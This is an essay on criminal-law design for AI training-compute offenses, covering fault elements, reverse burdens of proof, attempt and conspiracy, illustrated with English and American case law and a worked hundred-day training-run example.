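A Hong Kong building case is closer to the engineer's position. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 4 Interactive key cases*, a building collapsed and prosecutors charged the people involved in its construction with departing materially from the plans. There was no evidence that they realized the departure was material. The Privy Council, which hears appeals from some overseas territories and Commonwealth countries, held that the prosecution did not have to prove they realized this. It thought strict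 liability would make builders more vigilant.

A prosecutor could argue that AI developers, like builders, run a risky business and can check their figures in advance. An engineer facing a long sentence could reply that Parliament would not have made careless arithmetic a serious crime without saying so. It is hard to predict which argument would win, so Parliament should write the fault element into the offense.

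Clear wording in the statute would settle what the accused must know or suspect. One UK offense of funding terrorism applies to someone who knows, or "has reasonable cause to suspect", that money may be used for terrorism. In *R v Sally Lane and John Letts* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that the accused need not have suspected anything, as long as a reasonable person with the same information would have. The court noted that the equivalent offense in 1976 required actual suspicion and that Parliament changed the wording in 1989.

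The lawyer Barnard objected in *Is it right to criminalise those who carelessly but unintentionally fund terrorism?* that the offense "tramples on the presumption" that serious punishment requires a guilty mind. The court had said that this was not strict liability, because what the accused knew still matters, and that someone who commits the offense is not "in no way blameworthy". The same test would suit the training offense fairly well. A court would convict an engineer who ignored an obvious gap in his figures and acquit one whose records gave him no reason to doubt them.

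### *Staples* and the machine gun

American courts start from a similar presumption. In the US Supreme Court case *Staples v. United States* (1994), police searched Harold Staples's home and found an AR-15 rifle. An AR-15 normally fires one shot per trigger pull, but somebody had filed away a metal stop on this one and fitted parts from the military M-16, and it fired automatically when federal agents tested it. That made it a machine gun, and having an unregistered machine gun carried up to ten years in prison. Staples said it had never fired automatically while he had it.

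The trial judge told the jury that Staples only had to know he had a dangerous device of a kind likely to be regulated. The jury convicted him, and he received five years' probation and a $5,000 fine. The Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two, holding that prosecutors had to prove he knew about the features that made his rifle a machine gun.

The government had relied on an earlier case in which the accused did not have to know that his hand grenades were unregistered. The majority replied that he at least knew they were grenades, and nobody is surprised to learn that grenades are regulated. But about half of American homes contained a gun, and most guns were lawful. On the government's view, a person who inherited a rifle and left it in the attic could go to prison because its mechanism had worn down. The majority also doubted that Congress would, without saying so, impose a prison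 term on a driver who did not know that his car had begun to exceed an emissions limit between inspections.

Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought the jury's finding was enough. He believed Congress had wanted owners of such weapons to find out what they had.

### A developer who knows the run but not the total

The emissions example suggests that *Staples* also applies to measured limits, and the Justice Department soon accepted this for guns. Keeney (1996), in *Department Memorandum—Application of Staples v. United States*, told federal prosecutors to prove that a person charged with having a short-barreled shotgun knew that the barrel was under 18 inches or the whole gun under 26. Some courts had excused prosecutors from proving this where the feature was visible, but the department decided to prove knowledge in every case. If Congress created a training offense without mentioning fault,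 prosecutors would probably have to prove that the developer knew the total exceeded the limit. The developer would not have to know about the limit itself, because ignorance of the law is ordinarily no defense.

Requiring prosecutors to prove knowledge would rarely protect a large laboratory. Suppose an executive knows the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the length of the reinforcement learning, but says she never worked out the total computation. A jury could infer that someone who approved a budget of several hundred million dollars knew roughly how much computation it would buy. The Supreme Court expected knowledge to be easy to prove in most gun cases, since firing a machine gun once shows the owner what it is. American courts also generally treat deliberately avoiding a fact as knowing it, so an executive would gain little by ordering her staff not to add up the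 figures.

A small firm that downloads an open-weight model and adjusts it slightly is in a different position. If the law counts the original training, the firm may exceed the limit because of computation that another company carried out and never disclosed. The firm knows how much computation it used itself but has no way to discover the total. It is much like the owner of the rifle in the attic, and *Staples* would probably protect it.

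The government could argue that very large training runs are more like grenades than rifles, because everyone in the industry knows they are controversial and likely to be regulated. This argument is plausible for a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars, but it would become less so if the government kept lowering the limit to offset better training methods, since the offense would then apply to more and more ordinary businesses. *Staples* does not settle the question, because the majority called its decision narrow and based it on common sense about the particular object and the expectations of people who possess it. Congress could also explicitly remove the knowledge requirement.

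### Reverse burdens

If a legislature finds knowledge too hard to prove, it can require the accused to prove ignorance. English law has two versions of this reverse burden. Under a legal burden, the accused must show that the defense is more likely than not to be true, so a jury that thinks the chances are even must convict. Under an evidential burden, the accused only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove the defense beyond reasonable doubt.

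In 2004 the House of Lords decided two cases together, one of each kind. *Sheldrake v DPP* concerned the offense of being in charge of a car while over the alcohol limit, which allows a defense to people who prove that they were not likely to drive. A lower court had reduced this burden of proof to an evidential burden. It thought the likelihood of driving was the essence of the crime, so a man who had to disprove it could be convicted even though the court was unsure whether he had done anything seriously wrong.

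The Lords restored the legal burden, which they considered a proportionate response to the deaths and injuries that unfit drivers cause, according to *Sheldrake, Regulatory Offences and Reverse Legal Burdens of Proof* (Glover, 2006). Lord Carswell thought being in charge of a car while over the limit was antisocial in itself, and that the accused was the best person to show whether he had been likely to drive. Andrew Ashworth, the critic of risk-based possession offenses, was less comfortable with convicting someone who has a few drinks and sensibly decides to sleep in the back of the car.

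The other case concerned section 11 of the Terrorism Act 2000, which makes it a crime to belong to a banned organization. The accused has a defense if he proves that the organization was not banned when he last joined it and that he has taken no part in its activities since the ban. The Lords held that this placed only an evidential burden on him, as LCCSA's *Attorney-General's Reference No.4 of 2002* (2004) records. The offense was so broad that it could cover blameless people, such as someone who joined while the organization was legal. A developer who began a long training run just before the government lowered the limit would be in a similar position.

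Parliament had already reduced several other burdens in the same Act to evidential ones through section 118, headed *Defences* (2000). Section 118 covers the offenses of possessing suspicious articles and terrorist information, but not membership of a banned organization. For membership, the Lords therefore had to rely on the Human Rights Act 1998, which requires courts to interpret statutes compatibly with human rights where possible, a practice lawyers call "reading down" a provision.

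*Williams* shows how the courts weigh these considerations when the question is what the accused knew. Orette Williams had a gun that fired only blanks, but anybody could convert it to fire live ammunition with household tools. He had a defense if he could show that he did not know this and had no reason to suspect it. Even the prosecution's firearms expert had not suspected it until he took the gun apart.

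The Court of Appeal nevertheless upheld a legal burden. Williams knew where he had got the gun and what the seller had told him, while prosecutors would have struggled to find out. The judges also noted that the maximum sentence was ten years, compared with life in *Lambert* (2001). Oxford University Press' *Chapter 1 Interactive key cases* explains that the Lords in *Lambert* thought a man accused of possessing drugs should bear only an evidential burden on whether he knew what he was carrying.

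Glover argues more generally that people who choose to take up a lawful but dangerous activity accept stricter rules as a condition of doing so, and can fairly bear the burden of proving their defenses. This reasoning suits a company that trains very large models for profit, but it suits a junior researcher less well because she has little control over the training run and no access to most of the evidence.

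### The British draft's presumption of risk

These cases cast doubt on two provisions of ControlAI's draft bill. One is the presumption in clause 8(2) that work which materially improves a precursor skill, such as hacking, carries a substantial risk of leading to superintelligence.

Clause 8(2) does not state whether the developer can rebut the presumption. The next subsection, on breaches of the prescribed precautions, applies only "in the absence of evidence to the contrary", so a prosecutor could argue that the omission was deliberate. A court would probably reject that argument, because in *Sheldrake* Lord Bingham listed the chance to rebut a presumption as one of the things that make it reasonable.

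A legal burden would be hard to defend too. Williams could describe how he bought his gun, but a developer cannot know in the same way whether better hacking brings superintelligence closer. It would have to prove that better hacking does not bring closer a system that nobody has built, and its staff could face life imprisonment if it failed. The prosecution must still prove that the developer either failed to consider the risk properly or went ahead unreasonably, but that protection is weak if the risk may never have existed.

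Parliament could copy section 118, which also covers presumptions. A developer would have to produce credible evidence that its work carried no substantial risk, and the prosecution would then have to prove that it did. The drawback is that prosecutors would again need to prove a risk that experts disagree about. Parliament could instead avoid the presumption by creating an offense, with a lower penalty, of knowingly improving a precursor skill.

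### The draft's defense for individuals

Clause 22(1) treats an individual as guilty if they take part in activities that constitute or contribute to another person's offense under the Act. It does not require any knowledge or intent. Clause 22(2) gives the individual a defense if they show three things:

- they had no intention of taking part in activities that would or might amount to an offense or contribute to one;
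- they could not reasonably have known that they were doing so; and
- they took all reasonable steps to ensure that they were not.

The draft has no licensing scheme, so suppose the researcher's manager told her the company's lawyers had approved the work. In fact the company was deliberately training a model to break into networks. She had no bad intention, and a jury might accept that she could not reasonably have known the truth. But if she could easily have emailed the lawyers and did not, she fails the third condition and has no defense.

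A court would probably interpret "show" as imposing only an evidential burden, at least where the maximum sentence is life, because the offense is broad enough to cover blameless people. The offense of belonging to a banned organization was similarly broad. This would help the accused less than it seems, because she needs all three conditions for her defense. The prosecution could defeat it by proving beyond reasonable doubt that she had missed one reasonable step.

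Replacing "and" with "or" would make the defense too broad, since a reckless director could escape liability by showing only that he had no bad intention. It would be better to make the prosecution prove that the individual knew, or had reasonable cause to suspect, the facts that made the work illegal. Even the new offense of possessing an AI tool made for creating sexual abuse images of children, which has a five-year maximum sentence, gives a defense to people who prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what they had.

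### Whether a life sentence can be justified

The majority in *Staples* observed that the early offenses without a fault requirement usually carried fines or short jail terms. A severe sentence expresses severe blame, but an engineer who miscounts deserves very little blame.

Supporters of a ban could answer that intent should not matter because the possible harm is so great. English law allows a life sentence for someone who damages property while reckless about endangering life, even if they did not intend to kill and nobody is hurt. An executive who knows that a training run could produce an uncontrollable system and goes ahead without good reason is arguably at least as blameworthy.

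That precedent supports a life sentence only for people who are aware of the danger. The British draft goes further, because a developer who has never thought about superintelligence can still be reckless under clause 8. A judge must consider the offender's role, seniority and precautions in sentencing, so a junior employee would be unlikely to receive life. But she would still be convicted of one of the most serious crimes in the statute book, and she would have to rely on the judge's restraint to avoid a life sentence.

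Grading the offenses would match the penalty to the fault more closely. The maximums here are only illustrations:

| Offense | Fault element | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A company exceeds the limit without a license | None, but it has a defense if it took all reasonable precautions | A fine |
| A person takes part in an unlicensed run above the limit | Knowledge or recklessness about both the size and the missing license | Five years |
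| A person does so while aiming at superintelligence, or aware of a serious and unjustified risk of creating it | Intent or recklessness about the result | Life |

The engineer would not be guilty of anything, but his company would pay a fine if it had no system for checking his figures. The researcher would not be guilty either, unless she had suspected that her manager was lying. The executive could receive up to five years in prison, and prosecutors would have to prove more about her state of mind only if they sought a longer sentence.

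The British draft grades its penalties somewhat, since breaching the prescribed precautions leads only to a fine. But it sets the same maximum sentence, life imprisonment, for deliberately developing superintelligence and for failing to consider the risk.

Critics of grading might call five years far too short for a run that could have ended in catastrophe. A longer sentence would deter some executives, but it would not prevent an honest miscount, and it would give an engineer who discovered one a strong reason to hide it.

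### Permission as a defense

A license defense would make the executive's conviction easier to justify, because she would be guilty of starting a dangerous project without asking permission, which is wrong whether or not the project would have caused harm. English courts already make people who rely on a license prove that they have one, as in *R v Edwards* (1975), which concerned the sale of alcohol. This is fair because a license holder can easily produce the license.

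Such a defense would not by itself protect the researcher, whose company had no license to produce. In *Staples*, Justice Ginsburg noted that someone who wrongly thinks his machine gun is registered can still be guilty. But in *Ruan v. United States* (2022), the Supreme Court required proof that doctors accused of prescribing drugs illegally knew they were acting without authority. The legislature should therefore specify that a reasonable belief that a license existed is a defense.

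It could also publish a register of licensed training runs, so the researcher could check her manager's claim in a few minutes. If she did not check, it would be fairer to blame her. None of this would justify a life sentence for lacking a license, and it would not help anyone under a ban that offered no licenses.

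## Does a training offense avoid the problems of attempt?

Even with a well-chosen limit and a fair fault element, a training offense is worth creating only if it does something that the law of attempt cannot. The argument that it does has four steps:

1. Attempt works badly against AI developers for five reasons. Most of their work is preparation, they may not intend to create superintelligence, the legislature must define superintelligence, they may say that creating it was impossible, and they may stop partway.
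2. A training offense depends on none of these things.
3. Its limit tracks the danger.
4. A training offense is therefore the better instrument.

### Intention, definition and danger

At least in England, only three of the five reasons make attempt hard to prosecute. Under the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981*, neither impossibility nor stopping after going beyond mere preparation is a defense. The lack of a defense for stopping is more a problem for the public than for the prosecutor, since a developer that is already guilty has less reason to turn back. Attempt still works badly because problems with preparation, intention or definition could each defeat a charge.

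A training offense removes the difficulty over intention. Prosecutors would have to prove how much computation the developer used, and perhaps what she knew about it, but nothing about superintelligence. However, removing intention also makes punishment harder to justify. People convicted of attempt may have done no harm, but punishing them is fair because they intended to commit a crime. A developer who exceeds a compute limit may have neither caused harm nor planned any. The main justification for convicting her is that training runs above the limit are dangerous, so the argument depends heavily on its third step.

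That step holds only for a while. A fixed limit becomes less effective as training methods improve, and this may happen faster if AI speeds up AI research. Each reduction in the limit extends the offense to more ordinary businesses.

For a training offense, the legislature does not have to define superintelligence, but it does have to define training compute, including whether to count fine-tuning, merged models and distillation. This is easier because a statute can set counting rules that engineers apply before they train anything.

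### A hundred-day run

The difficulty over preparation also moves to a different point. Suppose a lab orders 12,300 chips in January, each averaging 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. It has them installed by July 1 and spends the fall preparing data. On January 1 of the next year, it starts a run that will use 1.06 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a constant rate over 100 days. The legal limit is 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counted over the whole run.

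The lab uses 1.06 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations a day, so it reaches the limit after about 94.3 days (100 ÷ 1.06). The crime is complete at about eight in the morning on April 5. Police who arrived the evening before would find thousands of chips running at full speed and a written plan to exceed the limit, but no completed offense.

They would also find a nearly finished model. By midnight it would have had 0.996 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training, and the lab could lawfully stop there and keep the weights. If the finished model would have been dangerous, this one probably is too.

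Supporters could reply that the limit is supposed to be well below the point of danger. A speed limit outside a school works even though a driver commits no offense until he exceeds it. If superintelligence needs a hundred times more computation than the law allows, it hardly matters that the lab becomes guilty on day 95 rather than day 1. This reply depends on the legislature knowing roughly where the danger begins. Nobody knows that, and better training methods shrink the margin every year. A cautious government would therefore want to intervene before the lab crosses the limit.

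### Charging an attempt to exceed the limit

To charge the lab with attempt before April 5, prosecutors would have to allege that it was attempting to commit the training offense. They would still have to prove intent and an act beyond mere preparation, as the law of attempt requires.

Intent would be much easier to prove on a charge of attempting to exceed a training threshold than on a charge of attempting to create superintelligence. Prosecutors would only have to show that the lab planned to exceed the threshold, and its engineers will have written down the planned total because they need it to book machines and set a budget. Nobody would have to predict what the model will be able to do. But the charge would fail against an engineer who had miscounted. Even if the completed offense required no fault, a person who believes that the total will be 0.96 × 10<sup>26</sup> is not trying to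 exceed 10<sup>26</sup>.

Two drink-driving cases suggest when the attempt would begin. In *Mason v Director of Public Prosecutions*, the man who opened his car door intending to drive had only prepared to commit the offense. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Moore* (2010), a man drove about 90 meters from a car park to an open gate leading onto a main road, where a police officer stopped him. He had not yet completed the offense, because it applies only on roads and in other public places. The High Court nevertheless held that he had gone beyond mere preparation.

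Much like Moore, a lab that has started its run will go on to commit the offense unless somebody intervenes. The lab's lawyers would point out that Moore was seconds from the road, while the lab has three months to go and its engineers may have to restart the machines several times. A court would probably still convict, because the run is the very act that the law forbids beyond a certain length.

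Buying the chips and preparing the data would probably not amount to an attempt. In *Regina v Campbell Tony* (1991), which concerned a planned robbery of a post office, the Court of Appeal thought it "extremely unlikely" that someone could attempt a crime before reaching the place where he could commit it. Preparing the data resembles drafting the unfinished document in LCCSA's *R v (1) Lewis Bowles (2) Christine Bowles* (2004), where the court held that steps toward making a false will were only preparatory. England's common-law offense of procuring materials for crime might have covered buying the chips, but the 1981 Act abolished it.

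It is less clear whether the lab has committed an attempt on December 31, when it has loaded the data and is making its final checks. Courts cannot say much in advance about such cases. When the Court of Appeal quashed an attempted rape conviction in *Sadeer* (Crimeline, 2018), it observed that the test is "not capable of much elaboration". An attempt charge would therefore let prosecutors act about 94 days sooner than the full offense does, and perhaps a few days more, but not during the year the lab spent preparing.

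American prosecutors might be able to act earlier where the "substantial step" test applies. But they would need a statute that covers attempts, because Congress adds attempt offenses to federal law selectively, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Attempt* (2020).

A careful lab could also make the charge harder to prove. It could plan a run of 0.99 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and wait until April to decide whether to continue. Its machines would do the same thing all winter, but prosecutors could show only that the lab had not yet decided, not that it planned to exceed the limit. English law on conditional intentions is unsettled, so the lab might well succeed.

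#### Conspiracy works better

Conspiracy could apply much earlier than attempt at most labs, because they have more than one decision-maker. The 1981 Act defines conspiracy as an agreement on a course of conduct that, if the parties carry it out as they intend, will necessarily involve an offense by at least one of them. Executives who met in January and approved a run they knew would take 1.06 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have agreed to commit the training offense before they bought any chips.

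If the offense is defined as training above a numerical limit, it no longer matters that the team only wanted a better product. Conditional plans are also less of an obstacle. An agreement to exceed the limit if early results are good would probably count as an agreement to commit the offense, just as an agreement to rob a bank if no police are nearby would. An agreement to discuss in April whether to exceed the limit would not.

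This supports the argument for a training offense, though the argument's four steps leave it out. The offense would give conspiracy law a definite object, so prosecutors could bring charges at the planning stage without proving anything about superintelligence. But a conspiracy charge would not help against one person who made all the decisions alone, and it would depend on investigators learning about the meeting.

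#### Stopping the run without a charge

Officials may not need to charge anyone to stop the run. ControlAI's draft bill would allow suspension notices. It would also let inspectors enter business premises if the minister reasonably suspected that someone was "about to" develop superintelligence unlawfully or automate AI research. The inspectors could test the lab's models and forbid the lab to watch the tests.

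A legislature could attach the same powers to a training offense. If an inspector found the plan in February, the minister could halt the run before it crossed the limit, and prosecutors would need to go to court only if the lab disobeyed. This would work only if someone inspected in time. The law of attempt would at least let police use powers they already had, because the 1981 Act extends any powers of arrest, search and seizure for the full offense to attempts at it.

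### Three ways to make the crime complete sooner

Instead of relying on attempt, a legislature could redraft the training offense so that the lab commits the full crime earlier.

The smallest change would be to criminalize *starting* a run planned to exceed the limit. The lab would then be guilty on January 1, 94 days earlier. An American bill introduced in 2025 uses similar words for a different purpose. It would impose requirements on frontier developers, including those that "initiate a training run" above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

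This redraft would make the law more certain, but it would not let prosecutors act much sooner, because a charge of attempt would probably be available from the same date. It would also convict a lab that would have stopped in March because the model was disappointing or its test results were alarming. The new offense also still depends on what the lab planned when it started. A lab that planned a run of 0.99 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and decided in April to continue past the limit would never have *started* a run planned to exceed it, so the original offense would have to remain in force alongside the new one.

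A second redraft would make it a crime to start any large run without a license. The legislature could avoid arguments about the plan if it defined a large run by the speed of the machines. Suppose the law required a license for training at more than 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. The lab's chips together perform about 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup>, so investigators could prove the offense on January 1 from the number of chips in use. A lab that stayed below 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second would need more than three years to reach the limit.

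The crime would again be complete 94 days earlier. In practice officials would often hear about a run even sooner, since a lab that wants a license has to apply before it starts. The burden would fall on harmless projects. A company that trained a weather model for a week at just over 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second would use about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, less than 1% of the limit, but it would still be guilty if it had not applied for a license. It could easily have obeyed the law, as long as officials decided quickly and refused licenses only for good reason.

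The third redraft would make it a crime to possess the capacity to exceed the limit. It would apply on July 1, when the lab finished installing its chips, about nine months before the run crossed the limit. Drink-driving law again offers a model, the offense of being in charge of a vehicle. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Watkins* (1989), the court described this offense as the lowest of three charges, below attempting to drive and driving. It covers people who have "not yet done more than a preparatory act", like the man in *Mason*.

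But a person in charge of a car while over the alcohol limit has at least drunk too much, and the owner of 12,300 chips has done nothing comparable. Cloud companies own this many chips, and so do companies that never train a large model but run finished ones for their customers. A defense like the one for a person unlikely to drive would not help a cloud company either, because it could hardly prove that none of its customers was likely to train a model.

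The legislature would also have to specify a time period, because even a few chips can reach any limit eventually. Reaching 10<sup>26</sup> operations within a year would take about 3,200 chips of the kind in the example. A ban at that level would be workable only if much of the computing industry were licensed. Some American politicians already want to restrict capacity directly. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill introduced in March, targets data centers rather than training runs.

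### Attempts at unfinished crimes

Moving the crime earlier also moves the attempt earlier. If possessing enough chips were a crime, taking delivery of them might be an attempt to commit it. Lawyers use the term "double inchoate liability" for stacking one unfinished crime on another in this way.

Under English law, a person can be guilty of attempting many preparatory and possession offenses. The Criminal Attempts Act 1981 lists offenses that nobody can be guilty of attempting, including conspiracy, but it makes no general exception for preparatory or possession offenses. For indictable offenses, an attempt carries the same maximum penalty as the full crime.

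Courts have applied this to section 14 of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, which makes it a crime to arrange a child sex offense. The case digest *R, Regina v* (2008) describes a man who asked someone to look for a girl of 12 or 13 for him. The Court of Appeal held that Parliament had meant section 14 to be wider than attempt, and that the man would have committed the full offense if the other person had agreed. According to LCCSA, the court also held that attempting to arrange such an offense is a crime. At Maidstone in 2019, a man received three years in prison for one such attempt and two years for another, according to a judgment published by Crimeline.

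In *Regina v Jones* (2007), a man wrote graffiti in train stations seeking girls aged 8 to 13 for sex, and a policewoman posing as a twelve-year-old replied. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction, although the prosecution had not identified any particular child he had tried to incite.

American judges have sometimes found it absurd to stack one unfinished crime on another. In 1874 a Georgia court compared an attempt to attempt to "the beginning of eternity or the starting place of infinity". Robbins (1989), in *Double Inchoate Crimes*, quotes this remark but defends some stacking. He found that prosecutors generally used it to get around the rules on how close to a crime the accused must have come. He would allow a stacked charge if the conduct is dangerous enough to punish and the definition of the unfinished crime permits it. He thought courts needed stacked charges only to fill gaps,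 so better statutes would reduce the need for them.

In its 2009 report, the Law Commission considered a related change, letting prosecutors charge people with attempting to conspire. Only three of the eight respondents who addressed the question were in favor, including the Crown Prosecution Service and a group of senior judges. The judges had in mind cases where police have recorded only some of the suspects' conversations and cannot prove an agreement. Most of the other respondents thought the harm too remote. Mr Justice Calvert-Smith preferred Parliament to legislate specifically when it wanted to punish remote harm. The Commission recommended no change, partly because existing offenses of encouraging and assisting crime already covered most of the same conduct.

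Remoteness from harm is a better objection than absurdity to punishing attempts to commit a preparatory offense. An attempt to exceed a compute limit makes sense, as does an attempt to drink and drive, and the lab in the example is running the machines when prosecutors charge it. A company that takes delivery of chips is much further from any harm. It would still have to install them, start a run, cross the limit and produce something dangerous, and it may not plan to do most of this. If a legislature made it a crime to possess the capacity, it should exclude attempts to possess it, as the 1981 Act excludes attempts to conspire.

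An offense based on section 5 of the *Terrorism Act 2006* is less of a concern, because section 5 already covers "any conduct in preparation" and leaves almost no earlier stage for an attempt to cover.

### The same lab under four laws

The next table gives the earliest date on which prosecutors could probably charge the lab under each of four laws, leaving out conspiracy. For this table, the possession offense bans having the weights of any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The lab orders its chips in the "first January" and starts the training run in the "second January".

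| Law | The lab openly wants superintelligence | The lab says it wants a better product |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt to create superintelligence | Second January, if this is the run meant to produce it | Probably never |
| Section 5 equivalent | First January or earlier | Never, unless other evidence proves the intention |
| Possession offense | April 5 | April 5 |
| Training offense | April 5, or second January as an attempt | April 5, or second January as an attempt |

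The fourth step of the argument is that a training offense is the better instrument, but this compares it only with attempt. A training offense is clearly better than attempt against the lab that denies wanting superintelligence. Against the lab that admits it, a section 5 equivalent applies at least a year earlier than even an attempt at the training offense. It would also still apply if the lab cut the run to 0.96 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which would take the run outside the training offense. Only the possession offense covers a thief who copies the weights in May and never trains anything.

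The laws also deal with the five difficulties differently. Ordinary attempt leaves four of them unresolved, and English statute has already resolved the fifth, impossibility.

| Difficulty | Section 5 equivalent | Possession offense | Training offense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the work is preparation | Removed | Left, because the weights exist only after training | Moved. The full crime comes late in the run, and work before the run is still mere preparation |
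| The developer may not intend superintelligence | Left | Removed, though the accused may have to know what the file is | Removed, though an attempt requires intent to exceed the limit |
| The law must define superintelligence | Left | Moved to defining the banned model | Moved to defining training compute |
| The result may be impossible | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| The developer may stop partway | Left. The first step completes the crime | Moved. The owner needs time to report the model and give it up | Moved. Stopping before the limit avoids the full crime but perhaps not an attempt |

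On its own, the full training offense treats a developer that stops partway better than either attempt or a section 5 equivalent does. If the lab sees alarming test results in February and halts, it has committed no crime, so it has a strong incentive to halt before April 5. But if prosecutors can charge an attempt from January 1, the lab is already guilty when the results arrive, and it faces the same maximum sentence whether or not it halts.

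A legislature could avoid this by adapting the Model Penal Code's defense of abandonment for a lab that voluntarily stops below the limit and reports what it has found. The lab would have to act before it learned that inspectors were coming, since otherwise it could keep training until somebody noticed. It would keep a model trained with almost 10<sup>26</sup> operations, unless the legislature made handing over the weights a condition of the defense. That condition would protect the public better, but a lab that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the model might then not report it.
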